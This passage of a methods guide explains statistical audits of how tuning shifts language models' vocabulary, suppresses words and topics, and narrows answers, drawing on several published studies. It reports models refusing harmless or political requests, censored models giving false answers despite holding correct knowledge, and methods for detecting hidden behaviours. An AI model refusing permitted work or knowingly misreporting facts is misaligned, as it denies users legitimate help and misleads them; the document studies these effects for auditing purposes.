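With enough text, hundreds of words will pass such a test, and the auditor needs to know which of them changed most. The two obvious rankings, by the difference between a word's two rates and by their ratio, both work badly. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) showed this with speeches on abortion by Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate. Very common words such as "to" and "the" dominated the ranking by difference. Obscure words dominated the ranking by ratio, which put variants of "bankruptcy" among the most Democratic words in the debate. Both rankings ignore chance variation, which is largest for common words when rates are compared by difference and for rare words when they are compared by ratio.

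Monroe and colleagues start from the log-odds ratio and correct it for this variation. Let y be the number of times a word appears in a corpus of n words, with the subscripts A (after) and B (before). The log-odds ratio is

δ = ln[(y_A + α) / (n_A + α₀ − y_A − α)] − ln[(y_B + α) / (n_B + α₀ − y_B − α)]

Each fraction is the odds of the word, meaning its count divided by the count of everything else. The terms α and α₀ come from a Dirichlet prior. In effect, the prior adds α₀ words of imaginary text to each corpus, α of which are the word in question. The variance of δ is approximately

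σ² ≈ 1/(y_A + α) + 1/(y_B + α)

and the auditor ranks words by z = δ/σ, which is large only if the ratio is large and the counts are high enough to measure it well.

The table shows each measure's result for three words, in corpora of a million words each. For the last column, the imaginary text is also a million words long and contains the words 60,000 times, 20 times and once, respectively.

| Word | Before | After | Difference per million | Log-odds ratio, no prior | z, no prior | z, with prior |
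|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60,000 | 61,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| nestled | 20 | 100 | 80 | 1.61 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| trattoria | 0 | 3 | 3 | infinite | undefined | 1.2 |

The difference puts "the" first and the log-odds ratio puts "trattoria" first, although nobody would care about either. The z-score puts "nestled" first.

One reason for the prior is that, without it, any word that appears in only one corpus, such as the one in the last row, has an infinite ratio. Adding the same small number to every word's count would fix this, but Monroe and colleagues recommend an informative prior, in which the imaginary text has the same mix of words as ordinary text. This prior pulls every estimate towards no difference, so only words with strong evidence stand out. In the Senate speeches, it replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the Republican top 20 with words such as "infant"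 and "brutal". An auditor could take the word proportions from a large collection of the model's earlier output. The size of the imaginary text is a judgement call, and making it large can hide real changes in rare words.

### Testing thousands of words

A model's vocabulary includes thousands of words common enough to test, so the auditor again has to correct for multiple tests. With 10,000 words, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each word from 0.05 to 0.000005, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.6 or a chi-square of about 20.8. In the example, "nestled" easily passes and "the" does not. The auditor can instead use half of the prompts to choose a short list of words, then test only those words on the other half. With 20 words, the threshold is 0.0025, but the selection and the test each use only half of the text.

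Neither approach accounts for the way words cluster. These tests treat every occurrence as an independent draw, but a writer who uses "radar" once is likely to use it again in the next sentence. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example involving a Mandarin construction that means "not X, but Y". In one public set of preference data, the construction occurred 145 times in the answers that judges preferred, and 41 of those occurrences were in a single answer. Removing the prompt behind that answer shrank the gap in frequency between preferred and rejected answers by about 74%.

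The remedy is to count the texts that contain a word instead of the word's occurrences. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez et al., 2024) calculated log-odds from the share of documents containing a word, to measure how widely the word is used rather than how often. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) likewise counted a word at most once in each continuation.

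Counting the texts that contain a word also helps to separate style from topic. A habit of style should appear in answers to many unrelated prompts, while a topic word will be concentrated in answers to the few prompts that raise the topic. If "nestled" appears 100 times, the model probably has a new habit if those uses are spread across 90 answers, but probably not if they come from three answers about a hotel with that name. Another approach is to compare different collections of prompts. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) calculates each word's z-score separately on two benchmarks and ranks words by the lower of the two scores, so a word peculiar to one benchmark can't reach the top.

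### How much text a rare word requires

Many of the words an auditor might care about are rare. The main simulations of Model Equality Testing used an average of 250 completions of up to 50 tokens from each model, which would be only 12,500 words even if every token were a whole word. If a model uses a word 20 times per million words, the auditor should expect to see it 0.25 times in a sample of that size. About 78% of such samples would not contain the word, even if the model had not changed. No general test on that amount of text can detect that this one word has vanished.

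If a word does not appear in a sample of N words, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/N, because a word with a rate of exactly 3/N has a 5% (e⁻³) chance of not appearing. For 12,500 words, the bound is 240 per million, twelve times the word's original rate. To show that the rate is below 5 per million, the auditor would need 600,000 words with no occurrences.

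A partial fall in a word's frequency is harder to establish. The table shows the p-values from an exact test for changes in a word that starts at 20 occurrences per million, assuming the counts equal their expected values. The significance threshold when testing 10,000 words is 0.000005.

| New rate per million | Words in each corpus | Count before and after | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 million | 20 and 5 | 0.004 |
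| 5 | 2.5 million | 50 and 13 | 0.000003 |
| 0 | 1 million | 20 and 0 | 0.000002 |
| 80 | 1 million | 20 and 80 | 0.000000001 |

With roughly 2.5 million words from each version, or more than 8,000 answers of 300 words, an auditor would detect a fall in a word's frequency from 20 to 5 per million a little more than half the time. Because the counts vary between samples, detecting it 90% of the time takes nearly 4 million words from each version. If the word comes in clusters, the auditor will need even more.

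A fourfold rise in a word's count is far easier to detect than a fourfold fall because it produces many more occurrences to count. In a million words, the rise in the table easily passes the threshold, while the equivalent fall is well short of it. A count also can't fall below zero, but it can rise with no practical limit. With corpora of equal size, a word that appears k times before tuning and never after has an exact p-value of 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is below 0.000005 only if k is at least 19. A word with 18 or fewer occurrences in the reference sample could therefore disappear entirely without passing the corrected test. A rise can be detected even if the word never appeared before tuning, as long as it appears at least 19 times after.

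The methods for finding inflated words can make this worse. With the million-word prior from the earlier example, the z-score for "nestled" is still 6.0 when its count rises from 20 to 100. When its count falls from 20 to 0, the z-score has a magnitude of only about 2.5, because the prior adds 20 imaginary occurrences to each corpus and the comparison becomes 40 against 20. Minimum counts can have a similar effect. To find words that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini overuses, Juzek considered only those that appeared in at least 20 of the model's continuations. This is sensible for finding overuse, but it excludes any word the model has stopped using.

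An auditor who already suspects a particular word can test that word alone, and a single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The p-value of 0.004 for a fall from 20 to 5 occurrences in a million words would then be quite convincing.

### Llama with and without post-training

Juzek and Ward suspected that preference tuning causes language models to overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate", which other researchers had noticed in published papers. At the time, Meta was the only major developer that had released both base and tuned versions of its models, so they compared Llama 3.2-3B Base with Llama 3.2-3B Instruct.

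They took 10,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, all from 2020, before language models were widely used. Dropping abstracts with fewer than 40 words left 9,853. They cut each in half and asked both models to continue the first half. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove repeated sentences and remarks such as "Certainly, here is...", which left 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct. They used a chi-square test to find the words whose rates differed between the two models.

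The table shows the five words with the largest increases and three others from the top 20. The counts in the last column follow from the study's figures, though the study does not report them. The Base rates are all multiples of about 0.61 per million and the Instruct rates are all multiples of about 0.565, so these must be the rates for a single occurrence.

| Word | Base, per million | Instruct, per million | Increase | Approximate counts |
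|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% | 1 and 91 |
| nuance (verb) | 0.6 | 39.0 | 6,302% | 1 and 69 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% | 4 and 211 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% | 2 and 71 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% | 4 and 139 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% | 7 and 221 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% | 1 and 29 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 | 1,477% | 1 and 17 |

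Many of these increases are clearly real. Nobody could put 7 occurrences of "underscore" against 221 down to chance. But the percentages are unreliable, because at least 14 of the top 20 words appeared only once in the Base corpus. If Base had happened to use "nuanced" twice, its increase would have been about 4,100% instead of 8,343%. The ranking has the same weakness that Monroe and colleagues found in raw ratios. On their z-score, without a prior, "underscore" scores 8.8 and "firstly" 7.7, while "nuanced" drops to 4.4 and "radar" to 3.2. (The first two rows are also probably the same word, since the software seems to have labelled some uses of "nuanced" as a verb.)

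Juzek and Ward report no correction for testing many words. An exact test on "necessitate", with 1 occurrence against 17, gives a p-value of about 0.0003, which is convincing if only one word was tested but not if 10,000 were. "Radar" would pass even the corrected threshold, with a p-value of about 0.0000002, but it isn't a habit of style. Several of the abstracts were about radar, and the word recurred in Instruct's continuations but not in Base's. Juzek and Ward attribute such oddities to the size of the corpus and suggest using more text. Counting the abstracts in which a word appears, instead of its total occurrences, would address the problem more directly. If Instruct's 29 occurrences came from five abstracts, for example, the comparison would be 1 against 5, a difference that could easily be chance.

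Instruct might use a word more than Base only because Base uses it too little, so Juzek and Ward also compared Instruct's continuations with the real second halves of the abstracts. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, it used 813 significantly more than the human authors did. This is good evidence that the tuned model had moved away from human usage, and that the list doesn't just reflect the base model's quirks. But the second comparison isn't an independent check on each word, because both comparisons use the same Instruct text. If chance had raised a word's count in that text, the word would tend to look inflated in both.

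Using GPT-4o to clean the texts is another weakness. Juzek and Ward asked it only to remove commentary, but it had to write out each cleaned abstract in full, so it could have changed some words to ones it tends to use. They cleaned both corpora the same way, which should cancel some of the effect, but not all of it if one model's text needed more cleaning.

### Whether raters prefer the inflated words

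Comparing Base with Instruct shows that something in post-training raised the use of these words, but not whether human judgements were the cause. Juzek and Ward therefore ran an experiment to test whether people like those who supply such judgements prefer text that contains these words.

GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. The researchers kept the 8,710 that were 90 to 110 words long and contained none of 21 notorious words such as "realm", since raters might have recognised those words. They scored each abstract by adding up the percentage increases of all its words and dividing by 1,000. For 30 of the original abstracts, they then paired a low-scoring version (average 1.7) with a high-scoring one (average 7.2) of similar length.

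The study recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, because AI companies often hire raters there. Each participant saw 20 pairs and chose the version they preferred. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the high-scoring version over the low-scoring one 52.4% of the time (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

The p-value overstates the evidence for this result because the chi-square test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, when they came from about 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It estimated the same preference of 52.4%, with a z-score of 33.2. But that z-score compares the preference with zero, and the relevant comparison is with 50%. Dividing 52.4 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 1.6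 percentage points, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The corresponding p-value is roughly 0.13, so by this more appropriate analysis the experiment did not establish a preference.

The score also depends on the unreliable percentages. A single use of "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the average total for a high-scoring abstract. In pairs where the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", participants chose that version 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put readers off, though they noticed the pattern only afterwards and call for more data. Llama wrote the two versions in each pair separately, so they could also differ in other ways. The researchers read through the pairs and found no clear pattern of such differences, but they could not rule one out.

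Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, or 46.8%. Of these, 158 failed items with a hidden instruction to click a certain button, 18 answered too quickly and 11 completed too few items. They note that other online studies have had similar rates. The exclusions make the remaining data cleaner, but they may make the participants less like real raters. Juzek and Ward suggest, as one explanation, that raters skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the exclusions may have removed some of the people most likely to show the effect.

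The small size of the preference does not by itself count against their hypothesis that training amplifies slight preferences. But even a firm result would show only that such raters could have pushed a model towards these words, not that the people who judged answers for Llama did so.

### Which stage of tuning raises a word's use

Llama Instruct differs from Llama Base in more than preference tuning. Meta also trained it to follow instructions, use software tools and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward considered preference tuning the most plausible cause of the increased word counts because none of the other stages was known to make certain words more frequent. They could not test that assumption with only these two models, since the test requires a copy of the model saved between the stages.

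Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026) provides some evidence against it. Parikh asked 105 language models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word". When free to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh then ran the prompts on open models whose developers had released copies from several stages of training. In three such series, supervised fine-tuning produced the largest single shift towards the answers that other models give, and the favourite word emerged at that stage. The later stages, including preference tuning, changed little. Supervised fine-tuning can clearly change which words a model favours, but choosing one word on request is a very different task from writing an abstract, so models may have come to favour "nuanced" in another way.

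The best evidence for running text concerns a construction rather than a single word. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that preference tuning is probably the decisive reason that models overuse "not X but Y" in English. The paper bases this partly on an earlier study by Juzek and Ward, and acknowledges that this is an inference because it did not compare base models with tuned ones. Peng and colleagues made that comparison for the Mandarin equivalent. They ran 1,061 Chinese prompts through 12 copies of open models from five families, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

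In all five families, the construction was more frequent after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. It rose again, and by more, after DPO in the two families for which copies from that stage were available. In Tülu 3, which is based on Llama 3.1, fine-tuning added about 0.02 occurrences per 10,000 characters and DPO added 0.15. In OLMo 2, the increases were 0.08 and 0.12. These increases are small and somewhat fragile. When Peng and colleagues left out answers that had hit the length limit, the construction became less frequent after fine-tuning in OLMo 2. Most of the open models also used it less than people do, even after tuning. Five commercial models heavily overused it, at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate, but outsiders have no copies of those models from earlier stages.

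If DPO raised the frequency because judges liked the construction, the construction should be more common in the answers they preferred. Among about 272,000 pairs in Tülu 3's preference data, 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones contained it. Among about 377,000 pairs in OLMo 2's data, which shares many prompts with Tülu 3's, the counts were 253 and 200. After Peng and colleagues adjusted for the length of the answers and their share of Chinese characters, the odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.04, and neither differed significantly from 1. The construction became more common after DPO in both families, but these data do not show that judges favoured it for its own sake.

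## Probing for words and topics that a model avoids

In ordinary text, a model can easily avoid a word without sounding odd. If tuning has suppressed "tuberculosis", the model's answers about a persistent cough can mention "a lung infection" or "other serious conditions" instead. Counting words would eventually reveal the loss, but only with far more text than most auditors collect. An auditor who suspects a particular word can use less text by writing a context in which that word is the natural choice and measuring how often the model produces it.

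### Building a probe

An auditor can send a base model the unfinished sentence "Robert Koch won the Nobel Prize in 1905 for his research on" without any instruction. The natural next word is "tuberculosis". A chat model needs an instruction, such as a request to finish the sentence in a few words, and every version under comparison should get the same one.

The auditor pairs each target word with a control, a word of similar kind and frequency that the auditor has no obvious reason to think the tuning affected. For "tuberculosis", the control might be "malaria", tested with the context "Ronald Ross won the Nobel Prize in 1902 for his research on". If the auditor suspects that tuning for medical caution has suppressed the names of serious diseases in general, the controls should come from outside medicine, because the probability of "malaria" may have fallen too.

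Each word needs several contexts because any one sentence may have other plausible completions. If the word is "tuberculosis" and the prompt is about Robert Koch, for example, a model that writes "cholera" isn't necessarily avoiding the word, because Koch studied both diseases. "The BCG vaccine protects infants against" has a different set of alternatives. The prompts should not supply the wording that the auditor wants to measure. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of a companion chatbot called Lita, describes a prompt that did. Of 184 short reflections that the chatbot wrote about itself, 99.5% opened with one of two stock phrases. The researchers first attributed this to the underlying model, then found that their own prompt had offered both phrases as examples.

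The auditor runs all the contexts on the changed model and on a reference, ideally the same model before tuning, and compares the change in the target with the change in the control. With t and c for the rates at which the model produces the target and the control, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the comparison is

Δ = [logit(t_after) − logit(t_before)] − [logit(c_after) − logit(c_before)]

Suppose the target falls from 60% to 7% and the control from 60% to 50%. The control may have fallen because the tuned model now opens some replies with a remark instead of finishing the sentence. Δ is about −2.6, so the target's odds fell by a factor about 13 times as large as the control's.

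The auditor should also record what the model wrote in place of the expected word. If it wrote "TB" for "tuberculosis", it has only switched to an abbreviation, but if it wrote "a serious lung disease", it may be avoiding the name.

### How many draws a probe needs

Suppose that in some context the reference model produces a target word 2% of the time and the tuned model produces it 0.1% of the time. In 400 draws from each, the auditor should expect about 8 occurrences from the reference model and 0.4 from the tuned model. The tuned model has a 67% chance of never producing the word in those draws. A result of 8 against 0 has an exact p-value of 0.008, which is convincing if the auditor tested only that word. With 100 target words, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005. The auditor would then need at least 12 occurrences from the reference model and none from the tuned model, which takes 600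 draws from the reference model on average.

A better context greatly reduces the number of samples needed. At a temperature of 1, if tuning lowers a word's score by 3 relative to all the others, the word's odds are divided by e³, or about 20, so a probability of 2% falls to 0.1%. The table shows the effect of the same drop in score in three contexts, treating the word as a single token.

| Rate before | Rate after | Expected occurrences in 20 draws | Expected occurrences in 400 draws |
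|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.4 and 0.02 | 8 and 0.4 |
| 60% | 7% | 12 and 1.4 | 240 and 28 |
| 99% | 83% | 19.8 and 16.6 | 396 and 333 |

In the 60% context, 20 draws from each version are enough. A result of 12 against 1 has a p-value of about 0.0004, which passes even the threshold for 100 words. But if the context makes the word almost certain, it remains the most likely word even after its score falls, and a typical result of 20 against 17 has a p-value of 0.23. The best contexts therefore make the word likely but not almost certain. Spreading the draws over many contexts is also better than taking them all from one, because 400 draws from a single sentence give a precise result for that sentence but little information about others.

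### The "flinch" measurements

In April 2026, Morgin.ai published measurements of this kind for several open models and called the effect the "flinch". According to its GitHub description, the benchmark uses sentences that plainly call for a particular charged word and measures how far the model lowers that word's probability.

Researchers hoping to make money on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, tuned an "uncensored" model (one altered so that it no longer refused requests) to imitate briefings by the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt. The model kept softening the charged words she had used. According to the researchers' summary, quoted by llmmadness in *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, they then tested seven base models from five laboratories. The models whose developers had filtered the training data for safety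 did not refuse, but they gave charged words only a fraction of the probability that models trained on open data gave them.

The benchmark uses token probabilities, so it requires access to log-probabilities or the model's weights. If a service returns only text, an auditor would have to estimate each probability by sampling repeatedly. The table above shows what this would require.

The comparison also can't show how tuning changes a word's probability, because models from different laboratories differ in their training data as well as their tuning. Even a base model, which has had no post-training, may give a slur a low probability because its developer removed pages containing the slur from the training data. To isolate the effect of tuning, an auditor would need to run the same contexts on a base model and a tuned version of that model.

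It is also hard to say how probable a charged word should be. One of the benchmark's sentences includes the phrase "the family faces immediate deportation". A language model predicts each word only from the words before it, and "eviction" or "financial" could also follow "the family faces immediate". The expected probability therefore has to come from a reference model. If that model's training data contained an unusual amount of angry political argument, every other model would seem to avoid charged words. Testing neutral words as well helps with interpreting the results. If a model also gives a low probability to "cauliflower" in a recipe that clearly calls for it, its predictions are just more spread out than the reference model's.

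A base model from the same developer may already avoid some topics, in which case comparing the tuned model with it will understate the avoidance or miss it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for looking for unusual behaviour in a model's internal activity. In a released base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, politically sensitive topics about China stood out more than any other group of topics, and in a DeepSeek base model they ranked in the top 5%. The method needs the model's weights, and the results don't establish that anyone intended the effect.

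### Refusals as suppression of a topic

A model can avoid whole topics as well as single words. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard censorship, in which the reply is a refusal, an error message or a canned denial, from soft censorship, in which the model answers but omits or plays down important facts. An auditor can count refusals fairly easily because they tend to use a few stock phrases.

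Benchmarks of needless refusal contain harmless requests, such as how to kill a process on a computer, that resemble harmful ones. The score is the share of these requests that the model refuses. A good benchmark also includes requests that the model should refuse, since otherwise a model could get a perfect score by never refusing anything. Running the benchmark before and after refusal training shows whether refusals have spread to its harmless requests.

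Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tried to find refused topics without starting from a list. Their program gets a model to name topics that it might refuse to discuss, then sends it six requests about each one. If at least half of the requests fail, the program records the topic as refused and uses it to find related topics.

To see how much the program would miss, the researchers ran it on the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, whose developers had published its safety training data. The data covered 36 topics. According to the abstract, the program found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the results by category add up to 30, which matches the 83% reported elsewhere in the paper. Asking the model directly to list its forbidden topics found 28, only slightly fewer, and took fewer prompts.

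Most of the topics that both methods missed were kinds of request, such as a user sharing a dream or expressing curiosity, rather than subjects. An earlier version of the program asked "What do you think of [topic]?" for every topic, which worked for obviously sensitive subjects such as fraud but not for refusals that depend on how the user makes the request. As with single words, the probe had to create the situation in which the model would avoid the topic.

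The program was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B tuned to reason before answering. It found refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that plain asking had not revealed. Perplexity, an AI search company, had tuned its own version to remove this censorship and checked it with a fixed benchmark. Rager and colleagues found that Perplexity's model answered such questions at full precision, but a copy with 8-bit weights refused some of them again. The compression was presumably not meant to restore these refusals, so the change appears unintended.

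DeepSeek-R1-70B's written reasoning is also sometimes empty, which can be a sign of avoidance. In a balanced set of 300 replies, the reasoning was empty in 96% of the refusals. But only about 60% of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals. The others included brief answers to harmless questions and longer answers that followed official Chinese positions. When the researchers forced the reasoning to be empty on 100 harmless requests that the model normally answered, it refused only three. Empty reasoning can therefore help an auditor find replies to read more closely, but it doesn't prove that a reply is a refusal, and it isn't the main cause of refusals.

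### Topics that drop out of the answers

Soft suppression is harder to measure because nothing in the reply marks the omission. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared the topics that models raised when asked to describe the best or most promising solution to climate change. They wrote 64 versions of the request and drew 50 answers to each from base and tuned models in eight open families. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to extract the key terms, sorted a sample of these into 48 topics by hand with help from clustering software, and used a classifier to assign the rest. In a manual check, 89% of the labels were correct.

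For each topic, they modelled the number of answers y, out of 50, that mentioned it:

y ~ Binomial(50, p)

logit(p) = α + β₁ × tuned + β₂ × large tuned + γ(family) + δ(prompt)

The terms "tuned" and "large tuned" are 1 for models of that type and 0 otherwise. The γ and δ terms account for some families and some wordings producing a topic more often than others. β₁ is then the change in the topic's log-odds from base models to tuned models of similar size.

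After tuning, renewable energy became much more common, while social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy all became less common. In the larger tuned models, the log-odds for renewable energy rose by 3.8, which multiplies the odds of the topic appearing by about 44.7. Peter and colleagues describe this as making the topic 44.7 times more likely to appear, but the increase in probability is smaller. If 20% of the base model's answers mentioned renewable energy, for example, this change would raise the share to 92%, which is still a very large increase but only 4.6 times as often.

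Tuning may not explain all of the change in topics. The tuned models gave shorter answers, and the equation has no term for length. One answer from the base version of Gemma 2 listed social justice, energy supply, mobility and agriculture in a single sentence, and a shorter one would have had to leave some of these out. Length could therefore account for part of the fall in other topics, but not for the rise in renewable energy. The researchers also ran the method on poverty and homelessness, where the log-odds of reforming the behaviour of landlords fell by 3.1, enough to take a topic from 20% of answers to about 1%. There they compared small base models only with much larger tuned ones, so the effect of tuning can't be separated from the effect of size.

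The direction of the change can differ between models. For example, the tuned open models mentioned nuclear energy less than their base versions did, but four low-cost commercial models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano, mentioned it much more often than the tuned open models did.

A model may leave a topic out of a short answer about the best solution to a problem only because it ranks other solutions higher. The auditor can check with a narrower prompt, such as a question about how changes to the economic system could reduce emissions. If the tuned model answers as fully as the base model does, tuning has changed its priorities but has not made it avoid the topic.

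### Politically sensitive questions

The largest comparisons of avoided topics concern politics. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models from China and five from the United States, in 100 separate conversations per model. With prompts in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. (Most of these models date from 2023 and the newest from early 2025, so the rates don't describe current services.)

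The models from China also tended to give shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals. DeepSeek had the highest rate of completely inaccurate answers, about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan's rate was only about 8%, but it refused most questions and so had fewer chances to be wrong. An auditor who measured only accuracy would have missed most of its avoidance.

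Like the models in the flinch measurements, these models come from different developers and learned from different text. Pan and Xu used two comparisons to narrow down the cause. If the only cause were that Chinese-language text contains less about censored events, the models should answer far more freely in English. They did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the two groups of models. Pan and Xu also used 30 less sensitive questions from the same set as neutral controls. The gap between the groups was much smaller on these questions, so a general difference in ability or caution can't explain all of it. Pan and Xu think that Chinese regulation is an important cause but say that their design can't establish this.

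American models also avoid some political subjects. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, gave ten commercial models seven kinds of request on behalf of a user in Australia, such as writing a critical pamphlet or a limerick. Each request was repeated with only the country changed, so each country served as a control for the others. For example, Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against King Charles III but not one against the king of Thailand, according to WGAU's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026).

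The models in the Oversight Board's study refused 14% of requests about countries with strong protections for speech, such as Japan and Chile, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. *An Export We Don't Want*, an account of the study by board member Suzor, reports that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey.

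This design shows that the models treat otherwise similar requests differently. It can't show that tuning caused the difference, because it doesn't compare any model with an earlier version. The board could not determine the cause either, but suggested that the models may have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies may have weighed their legal risks. If a company chose to refuse such requests, the refusals would not be an unintended change.

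### Telling ignorance from suppression

When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, one model replied that he was a Japanese scientist. The model may have been avoiding the subject, or it may never have learned who he was. A single reply isn't enough to tell which, but repeated sampling sometimes is. If a model usually gives a false answer but occasionally gives a correct one, with details it could hardly have guessed, then it has the knowledge and something is keeping that knowledge out of most replies.

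Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They drew ten answers to each question and checked them against more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model. The models often refused or gave false answers, but sometimes answered correctly. The researchers chose the questions for low accuracy from a pool of 960, preferring those with a mixture of true and false answers, so the results don't show how often the models are wrong about Chinese politics in general.

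A correct answer shows that the model knows something only if the answer is too specific to guess easily. A model that knows nothing will get a yes-or-no question right about half the time, but it is unlikely to produce "Tank Man" by luck when asked how people remember Tiananmen Square. A lack of correct answers doesn't prove ignorance, because a model that answers correctly 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of giving no correct answer in ten samples.

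Asking a question in a different context provides more evidence of what a model avoids. Casademunt and colleagues found that the models gave more correct facts when the prompt's format changed or when unrelated questions and answers came first. They also fine-tuned the models on examples of honesty unrelated to China. For one model, this raised the share of facts it got right over ten answers from 26% to 73%. The training examples did not contain these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

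A simpler test needs only text. The researchers showed each Qwen3 model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. Both models judged the accuracy of their answers almost as well as an uncensored model did. If a model can recognise its own answer as false, it probably didn't give that answer out of ignorance.

These tests show that a model has knowledge missing from its usual output, but not which stage of training suppressed it. An auditor who has the base model can ask it the same questions. If the base model answers correctly and the tuned model doesn't, tuning either suppressed the knowledge or erased it, and the tests above can help determine which.

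### Calibrating a probe on a known case

An auditor can measure a probe's power by testing it on a model trained to avoid known words. The auditor fine-tunes one copy of an open model to avoid, say, 20 words on their list, and fine-tunes another copy on similar text without training it to avoid any words. The share of the 20 words that the probe flags in the first copy estimates its power, and the share of words that it flags in the second estimates its false-alarm rate.

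An auditor who controls decoding can set the strength of the avoidance exactly. Subtracting 3 from a token's score before each draw, at a temperature of 1, reproduces the fall from 2% to 0.1% in the earlier example. Subtracting 1 or 2 instead tests whether the probe can detect smaller changes. This method takes little compute, but it affects only the chosen token, whereas tuning might also suppress the word's synonyms or the whole subject.

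An instruction can also create a known case of avoidance for testing a probe. The developers of Lita told the chatbot not to use poetic language and listed specific words to avoid. The instruction applied to its replies but not to its reflections about itself. *Where the Evidence Lives* reports that the listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer per character in the replies than in the reflections. A useful probe should detect a difference this large. But conversation and reflection are different kinds of writing, so the words might have been somewhat rarer in the replies even without the instruction.

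Casademunt and colleagues point out that behaviour that researchers plant in a model can be unusually narrow, and so easier to find than behaviour that arises in ordinary training. All such tests may therefore overstate a probe's power on models that were not deliberately edited. A harder and more realistic test would be to tune a copy on thousands of good answers that happen never to contain the word, since unintended suppression could easily arise that way.

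## Measuring whether answers have become more alike

After tuning, a model's answers to the same prompt may become more alike even if it still uses every word and covers every topic it did before. For example, it might answer every request for a story about the sea with one about a lonely lighthouse keeper, worded differently each time. To detect this, an auditor draws several answers to each prompt from the model before and after tuning, then compares how much each version's answers to the same prompt vary.

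### Four measures of variety

Karouzos and colleagues used four measures, each sensitive to a different kind of difference. All of them start from K answers to one prompt.

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measures variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. If the K answers together contain T n-grams, of which U are different, and the model's vocabulary has V tokens, then

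EADₙ = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ])

The final score is the average for n from 1 to 5. The denominator is the average number of different items that T random draws from V equally likely items would give. It corrects for length, because longer texts repeat more words by chance and would otherwise look less varied. But the correction is small. With 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the denominator is about 9,516, which is 5% below T. Real text repeats common words far more than random draws would, so length still affects the score.

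The embedding measure concerns meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that another model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. With eᵢ for the embedding of answer i, the measure is the average distance between pairs:

D = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

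The contradiction measure uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates the probability that one text implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. For each pair of answers, the auditor subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication in each direction, then averages the two differences to get sᵢⱼ. The score is 1 minus the average of sᵢⱼ over all pairs. It is 0 if all the answers imply one another, 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if they mostly contradict one another.

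The Vendi score turns the embedding similarities into an effective number of different answers. The auditor puts the cosines in a K × K table, divides every entry by K, and finds the eigenvalues λᵢ of the resulting matrix, which add up to 1. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

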